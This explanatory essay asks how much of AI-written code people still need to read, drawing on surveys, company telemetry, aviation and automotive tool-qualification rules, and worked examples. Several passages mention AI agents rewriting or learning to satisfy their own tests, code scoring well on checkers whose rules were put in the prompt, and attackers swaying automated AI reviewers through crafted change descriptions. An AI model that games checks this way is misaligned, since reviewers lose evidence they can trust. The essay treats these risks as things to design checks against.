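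Human reviewers miss problems that AI tools detect. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reports that the company ran AI review on 28 of its own changes that people had already approved, and every one produced findings that it classed as critical. Faros sells software for managing AI-assisted development. If all those findings were critical, its human reviewers had been catching very little.

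A model that reviews its own code may repeat its original misunderstanding, much as programs written by different models failed on the same inputs. One developer in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) expected that the AI "doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Two AI reviewers missed 19 regressions in the Bun port. A reviewing model can also check the code only against the request it receives, so it may miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

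AI review hasn't clearly relieved human reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with the number of changes. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the longest queues may have been the first to try the tools. Companies are still building them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that in November Anthropic released a test version of agents that review changes on GitHub.

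### What surveys and company records show

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the best-known figure on AI reviewing its own work. About 47% of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The figure comes from a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review.

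In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them are in both this group and the 47%, so the 47% haven't all stopped reading. However, about 58% said that reviewers understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said that reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said that their organisations track defects that reach users. The rest would have trouble estimating p in the formula for the cost of reading, so they couldn't tell whether their reviews were worth the time.

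Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses telemetry, the automatic records from developers' tools, rather than surveys, which record what people believe about their work. The data covers 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most. The company's August essay presents a later analysis of the most recent 12 months.

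| Change from low to high AI use | March 2026 analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Bugs per change | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Incidents per change | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |

Taken together, the two analyses make it unlikely that missing reviews were the main cause of the incidents, meaning failures in running software such as outages. Many commentators had concluded from the March figures that teams were skipping review and that this was causing failures. But in the later analysis, unreviewed merges rose more than twice as much as in the earlier one, while incidents per change rose far less. If missing reviews had been the main cause, incidents should have risen more too.

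The March figures are also inconsistent. If a team has 58% more incidents and 243% more incidents per change, it must be merging less than half as many changes as before. Yet Faros reports that merges per developer rose by 16%. The company may have calculated the figures from different groups of teams, since not every customer records incidents. The later figures are compatible, and would mean that teams were merging about twice as many changes, each slightly more likely to cause an incident.

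Both analyses have other limits. Faros gives no starting level for unreviewed merges, so a rise of 31% could mean from 10% to 13% of changes or from 40% to 52%. In March it had not adjusted for the size of changes, although a change with 50% more code can contain more bugs. Anything else that changed over the same period would also look like an effect of AI. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the changes in the March data, so the figures describe people who use AI tools, not agents working alone. Faros blames the quality of the code that reaches reviewers and argues against simply adding more review.

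Economists found a different pattern with a stronger method. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard used records from the analytics company Jellyfish on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare those that had adopted them with those that had not yet done so. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the results for coding agents:

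| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, at the edge of statistical significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Chris Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the surge in code by approving it unread. He withdrew this claim after reading in the paper that the typical firm had moved people from writing code to reviewing it. He now thinks that reviewers are still keeping bad code out, and that pull requests rose 36% while completed tasks rose only 14% because of the work reviewers send back. The difference could also arise because developers are splitting tasks into more pieces or making changes that no task called for.

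The Harvard data don't include incidents, and firms that pay for an analytics service may be more disciplined than most. Still, the study is the best evidence so far on what happens when AI use rises and people keep reviewing. It found that work slows down and bug reports stay about level. It can't show what would have happened to bug reports if the same firms had stopped reviewing.

Researchers also disagree on whether review is disappearing. Agarwal and colleagues found that on GitHub, agents' changes were becoming less likely to be merged without human review, while Faros found that unreviewed merges were increasing inside companies. Agarwal and colleagues add that the result of their comparison between agents and people can reverse, depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. They also cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved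 more and commented less as they got used to agents' changes. A project could therefore still require someone to approve every change, while those approvals became weaker evidence that anyone had checked the code closely.

Some companies have tightened their rules after failures. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, reports that Amazon's retail division had a jump in outages caused by its own AI agents. The division now requires a senior engineer to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes.

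### Teams that chose to stop reading

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to care how their code reads, is the best-known programmer to give up reading AI-written code. On 23 July 2026 he wrote that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because only then could he benefit from their speed. He relied on what he called extreme constraints, including several kinds of tests, measures of code quality and mutation testing. In mutation testing, a tool makes small deliberate mistakes in a program, such as changing the plus sign in `increment` to a minus, and checks that at least one test then fails. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from both the program and the tests.

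Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin as saying that he doesn't review AI-written code for the same reason he doesn't review a compiler's binary, and that he trusts a properly constrained AI "within limits". The comparison weakens because his constraints are mostly tests, which an agent can learn to satisfy.

Martin's method kept changing. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, quotes him on 19 August as saying that wrestling with the agents was hard, focused work that took all his engineering skill, "even though I barely look at the code". A few days later he described a loop in which one agent diagnoses problems in the running program, another fixes them and a third audits the fixes. By October, according to Seemann, Martin had "walked back" his use of the harness, the set of constraints around the agents. The harness was part of the substitute for reading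 that had given him confidence in July. Seemann doesn't report that Martin went back to reading the code.

Others defended the July position. In *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), a developer who started programming in 1981 and led teams at Microsoft writes that Martin is completely right. Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta whom Osmani describes, works alone and has largely stopped reviewing code. He runs 20 to 30 agents at once and submits around 40 changes a day. He writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automatic gate checks their code before it is merged. Chen has therefore thought about what each change is for, but not about how the code does it. Osmani warns that the method suits a person with no team and no ten-year-old system to maintain.

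StrongDM, which makes security software, went further and made the ban on human review a rule for its AI team. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that such a rule upends how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulations are not prepared for it. McCarthy explains that the team keeps its scenarios outside the code partly because an agent can rewrite a test stored with the program. The team runs the scenarios against imitations it built of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. The imitations then become part of the trusted base. If the copy of Okta accepts a login that the real Okta would refuse, every scenario can pass and the product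 can still fail. Similarly, Axon's proofs held for a processor that rounded differently from the real one.

CodeRabbit's rule is less absolute. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company counts the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip review until their record improves. These counts at least provide the evidence that is missing elsewhere, although Gill gave no figures.

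None of these accounts compares the number of faults before and after people stopped reading the code. They show that capable people can work this way for months and remain satisfied, but a team whose faults had not yet surfaced could be just as satisfied. Other projects have made the opposite choice on equally little data. Newman and colleagues note that the Linux distribution Debian and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change.

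Anthropic runs many automatic checks on the code Claude writes. In a September post quoted by Willison, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, argued that Claude's production code should meet a higher bar than human-written code. The checks he listed were tests, daily random testing, and automatic code and security reviews. He warned that without them, a team can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain.

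Google DeepMind has published one of the few figures on human involvement in coding at a leading AI company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure counts any involvement, so it doesn't show how many changes somebody read. Kun Chen, for example, steers all of his agents' work but reads hardly any of the code, and a similar survey would count his changes as having human involvement.

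## Which human checks remain

StrongDM's AI team forbids human review of any change, while Debian requires it for every change. A team can also decide for each change whether to review it, since correcting a caption on a help page and rewriting a password check require different evidence. Safety engineers already have rules for such decisions because they depend on many tools that nobody has proved correct.

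### When an aviation tool needs qualification

DO-330, a companion to the aviation standard DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means gathering enough evidence to rely on its output. Most tools don't need this. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the organisations that publish these standards, says in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a tool needs qualification only if a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a task that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output.

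Ordinary compilers are exempt from qualification because the team tests the finished program anyway. Many companies have used GCC for Level A software, according to the forum's *Complier Clarifications* (2019). Each acceptance covers only one product. CompCert needed qualification for the ATR computer because the manufacturer wanted to claim certification credit for using the compiler.

The forum also describes a program that turns diagrams into source code for Level A software. The program needs no qualification if engineers compare the code with the diagrams. Otherwise it needs the strictest kind, which has 76 objectives. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them usually has to meet 14.

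An AI code generator whose output nobody checks is in the same position as the unchecked diagram program, and it would have little chance of qualifying. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that even at the second-lowest of the five levels, someone has to describe everything the tool does and verify that it does so. Nobody can write such a description for a language model. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that a team can reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool's version, environment and requirements stay the same. Frequent model updates would make that difficult. In practice, a team that followed these rules would have to verify the AI-written code rather than the tool.

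The rules also apply to verification tools. Pothon notes that DO-178C relies on several successive checks, so that one can catch what another misses. A program that compares source code with a coding standard needs only the lowest level of qualification. The required level rises if a team also uses the program's result to drop another check on the most critical software. A team that let a proof checker replace both testing and review would likewise need stronger grounds for trusting the checker. If an agent wrote the checker, someone would have to verify the checker or qualify the agent to the same level, under a DO-330 rule that the Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes in another paper.

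### Impact, detection and probability

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades tools by two properties: whether an error in the tool could affect safety, and how likely the team is to prevent or catch that error. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives three degrees of confidence for the second property. They combine as follows:

| Could a tool error affect safety? | High confidence of catching it | Medium confidence | Anything less |
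|---|---|---|---|
| No | No qualification | No qualification | No qualification |
| Yes | No qualification | Level 2 | Level 3 |

A team can avoid qualifying a tool by adding checks around it. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, analysed 37 tools that a company used to write software for cars. At first, 11 of them needed qualification, but only one did after the company added some checks and restrictions. Most of these additions took little effort, such as checking a log to confirm that the compiler had run with the right options.

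Slotosch and colleagues also point out that the same compiler translates both the product and its test program. A test will probably expose a compiler bug that affects the product, but a bug that affects the test program could hide a fault in the product. Similarly, an agent that writes both a feature and its tests could make a mistake in the tests that hides a fault in the feature.

In *I still care about the code*, Böckeler weighs impact and detection too, but she adds the probability of a fault. ISO 26262 leaves probability out when it grades a tool, and engineers assume that anything that can go wrong will. That is safer for AI-written code, because you can't tell from a model's average fault rate which changes are faulty. As a practical test, Böckeler suggests imagining that you are on call for the application and asking at what point you would be comfortable deploying a change of 1,000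 or 5,000 lines.

### What regulators say about AI tools

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, applied the aviation principle to AI in a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities. It says AI tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but a company that relies on unverified output for safety should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper concerns AI tools in general and does not discuss code generators. EASA also warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a clear and workable role. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of lines without time to read them does not have such a role.

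Regulators and standards bodies are still writing more detailed rules. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, but Unmanned Airspace reports that they leave generative AI to a later extension. The scope of a planned international standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440, includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to the British standards body BSI. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that as of June 2026 the draft had an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

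A company could also propose a different kind of evidence. The US regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules, but not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

Most software is outside these regimes, but the same reasoning works for ordinary changes. The three that follow are invented examples.

### A library port with the old version at hand

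When an agent translates a date-parsing library from C to Rust, the team can use the old library as an oracle, a source of expected answers for the new one. For example, the old library determines whether "03/04/26" means 3 April or 4 March. The team can run both versions on millions of random strings and on every date in its own records. It can also run them side by side in production for a month, using only the old library's answers and logging every disagreement. For some functions, a translation validator may be able to prove that the two versions agree.

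The comparison doesn't cover strings that are in neither the generator's output nor the records. It may also miss differences in speed or memory use, and problems that occur when two parts of a program call the library at once. It also can't determine whether the old behaviour was right. If the old library reads 29 February 2027, which does not exist, as 1 March and the new one reports an error, a person has to choose between the two behaviours.

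A person should read three things:

- The program that compares the two versions. If it compared only the years, it would pass a library that swapped days and months.
- The list of differences that the team has decided to accept.
- Every passage marked `unsafe`.

The team should also test the version it will release. One of Bun's regressions appeared because Rust leaves debugging checks out of released programs. Once all these checks are in place, the team can reasonably leave the rest of the port unread, unless an undetected fault could do serious harm in the programs that use the library.

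### A new billing rule described in prose

A manager writes, "Customers who cancel partway through a month get their money back for the days they don't use." A customer who has paid $50 for March cancels on the 10th. The request allows at least four refunds:

| Does 10 March count as a used day? | Days in the month | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31 | $33.87 |
| No | 31 | $35.48 |
| Yes | Always 30 | $33.33 |
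| No | Always 30 | $35.00 |

Nobody has yet decided what the program should do, so no evidence about it can show that it is right. Someone who knows the company's contracts has to pick a row. The team can then turn some worked examples into tests, check on random inputs that a refund is never negative or larger than the payment, or have the agent prove that the program follows the formula. The team can also apply the new rule to last year's cancellations without paying anyone, and ask an accountant to look at the largest refunds.

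These checks could still miss cases that nobody considered, such as a customer who had a discount, paid a year in advance, or cancelled twice in the same month. A person therefore has to read the exact rule and the examples, and look for missing cases.

They may as well read the calculation too. It might be ten lines long, about as long as an exact statement of the rule. The code that stores the refund, shows it on the account page and emails the customer will be much longer, and there the team can rely more on tests and restrictions. For instance, the payment system could refuse any refund larger than the original payment, whatever the new code requests. Some wrong refunds would get through, but the company could usually correct them.

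### A change to login code

An agent adds a "remember me" option. The site stores a secret token on the user's computer and accepts it instead of a password for 30 days. The new code contains this:

```
if token.expires > now or token.owner == user:
    log_in(user)
```

The `or` should be `and`. The agent's two tests check that a user's own current token works and that someone else's expired token doesn't, and both pass. But anyone with a current token can log in as any other user, and a user's own token still works after it expires.

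A careful reviewer reading the line would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. Random tests would find the worse problem only if they tried one user's current token on another user's account. A trial release would probably not expose it, because honest users use only their own tokens. Monitoring might not help either, since an intruder would look like a customer who had logged in normally.

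A proof could have caught this mistake if someone had specified that the site must accept a token only if it is current and belongs to that user. The proof would not cover rules nobody wrote down, such as a rule on whether changing a password should cancel all remembered logins.

By the standard of ISO 26262, this change combines a serious impact with a low chance of detection. A person other than the developer who set the agent to work should therefore read the stated properties and every line that helps decide who gets in. An AI reviewer can add to this review but not replace it. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) cites work by Mitropoulos and colleagues in which the description of a change swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could refine the description against a copy of the review system succeeded in every case tested.

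The team can review less code by putting all such decisions in one small module and preventing the rest of the program from logging anyone in. An agent could then redesign the login page without anyone having to reread the security code.

### Reading the specification and the tests

In all three examples, a person reads something shorter than the whole change. Böckeler reviews at least the test code. A good test is concrete enough for people who don't program to check. For example, a billing clerk can confirm that a cancellation on 10 March should produce a refund of $33.87. But readers notice a wrong example more easily than a missing one, and even short formal specifications often contain mistakes, as the audit of CLEVER showed.

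An agent can also write so many tests that reading them takes as long as reading the program. One solution is to keep a short list of tests that a person has approved and the agent cannot change. The agent can then write any number of other tests for its own use.

Links between code and requirements can also make the code easier to read. At the car parts maker AUMOVIO, comments in the code cite numbered requirements. In Zinovyeva and colleagues' example, one requirement is that a function must check that an engine's speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The reviewer can compare the few lines of code that cite this requirement with the one sentence that states it.

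Zinovyeva and colleagues built an AI assistant for AUMOVIO with separate commands to generate, edit and verify code. Developers can run verify themselves on any code, because the researchers consider a check unreliable if the agent can skip it. Nine developers who tried the assistant for two weeks reported using verify more than the other commands, including on code they had written themselves.

The verify command only matches patterns in the text, so it can't follow a value through a program. AI-written C code scored higher on it than the code AUMOVIO's engineers had shipped. The model had received the checkers' rules in its prompt, and the researchers conclude that the higher score reflects what the checkers measure rather than better code. A person therefore has to judge whether a check measures what matters, because a high score doesn't show that it does.

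### Limiting what the code can do

Slotosch and colleagues distinguish checks, which detect an error after it happens, from restrictions, which prevent it. For AI-written code, the most useful restriction is often a limit on what the code can access. Suppose an agent writes a program that draws charts of a shop's sales. The shop can run it under an account whose only permission is to read the sales table. The charts may still be wrong, but the program can't delete orders, read passwords or send data to another computer.

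A person then reads the list of permissions, which may be a few lines long, and the agent must not be able to change it. The restriction works only if the operating system or database enforces it, since the agent can break a rule that is only in its prompt.

Access limits do little to prevent misuse of the access a program needs. The refund code must be able to request refunds, and the login module must be able to log people in. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. A program that can read customers' addresses and connect to the internet can leak the addresses, even if it needs both permissions.

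### Auditing a random sample

For low-risk changes, a team can read a random sample and use it to estimate how many of the others are faulty. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3/n rule, with changes in place of test programs. To be 95% confident that the fault rate is below a given limit, a team needs about this many audited changes:

| Limit on the fault rate | No faults found | One fault found | Two faults found |
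|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

These numbers assume that the auditor notices every fault. If auditors notice only a share r of the faults, a clean audit of n changes gives a weaker limit:

```
fault rate below about 3 / (n × r)
```

If r is one half, 300 clean audits support a limit of only 1 in 50. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100 requires 600 clean audits.

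A team that merges 50 changes a week and audits one in ten would need 60 weeks to audit 300 changes. By then the team would probably be using a newer model. The team could audit every change for the first six weeks after switching to each new model and then audit a smaller share. At half an hour a change, the audits in those six weeks would take 150 hours.

A limit of 1 in 100 may also be too weak. At 50 changes a week, it would allow up to 26 faulty changes a year. That may be acceptable for captions and charts, but not for login code, where the team would have to read every change. A sample of mostly caption changes gives no useful limit for login changes, so each kind of change needs its own sample.

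The team should choose which changes to audit after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take more care over them. Auditing one change in ten finds at most about a tenth of the faults. The audit is mainly useful for checking whether the team can keep leaving the rest unread.

### Gradual release and monitoring

In a gradual release, a company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users and compares the errors they encounter with everyone else's. If the numbers look normal, it adds more users. If not, software automatically restores the old version.

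How well this works depends on the amount of traffic. Suppose a fault makes one request in 10,000 fail. The chance that it has appeared at least once is about 10% after 1,000 requests and 95% after 30,000. But a single failure may go unnoticed among ordinary ones. If one request in 1,000 already fails for other reasons, 900,000 requests would normally produce about 900 failures, give or take 30. The fault would add 90, which is enough to stand out. A large website might handle that many requests in minutes, while a business with 2,500 a day would need almost a year.

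The comparison also works only if the software can detect the fault. A crash produces an error message, but a refund of $35.48 instead of $33.87 doesn't. Some faults appear only at certain times, such as the end of the month, so a short trial may miss them. Restoring the old version doesn't recall emails, reverse payments or recover deleted records. Gradual release therefore works best for frequent, detectable failures that do little harm before the software restores the old version.

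Monitoring continues after every user has the new version. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending code review into this period. Teams would treat released code as provisional, and AI agents would watch for unexpected behaviour, unusual resource use and signs of security problems. The proposal includes no measurements to show how many faults such agents would catch.

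Simpler monitoring compares two numbers that should match. Each night, a program could compare the refunds that the billing system recorded with the money that left the company's bank account. This would catch a refund paid twice but recorded once, though not a misunderstanding of the rule, because both numbers would then contain the same wrong amount. Someone still has to decide which numbers to compare and respond when they differ, and by then some customers will have received the wrong amount.

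### Who answers for the change

Even if AI-written software had fewer faults than software that people write and review, some faults would remain. Seemann distinguishes faults with reversible effects, such as a wrong discount, from those with irreversible effects, such as a fatal radiation overdose. He imagines a programmer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that he can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release.

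Seemann argues that courts may assign responsibility in ways that have little to do with how a company produces its software, though he doesn't claim that this would be fair. He points to Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case in which individual developers may have to take the blame. He also compares unread code with Tesla's driver assistance system, which Denmark provisionally approved in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible and pays attention. He expects people to risk not paying attention.

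In its roadmap for AI in aircraft, the FAA similarly advises treating AI as a tool, not as a human, and assigning responsibility clearly. Under that principle, a company could not name an AI agent as responsible for a change.

Since long before AI agents existed, the Linux kernel has required every change to carry a "Signed-off-by" line from the person who submits it. Maintainers who pass the change on add their own. Under the kernel's guidance on AI assistants, agents may not add this line, and the person who submits AI-written code must review it and take full responsibility for it. Signing certifies that the person has the right to contribute the code, not that the code is correct, but it also lets maintainers know whom to ask when a change causes problems.

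A signature doesn't make code safer unless the signer has grounds for signing. Kun Chen, for example, submits more changes than anyone could read closely. Aleti and colleagues suggest that people inspect the evidence for a change instead of all its code, and judge whether that evidence justifies relying on the result. For the refund rule, the evidence could include who chose the formula, which tests the agent could not alter, and what the program is allowed to do. The evidence should come, as far as possible, from people and tools that the agent doesn't control.
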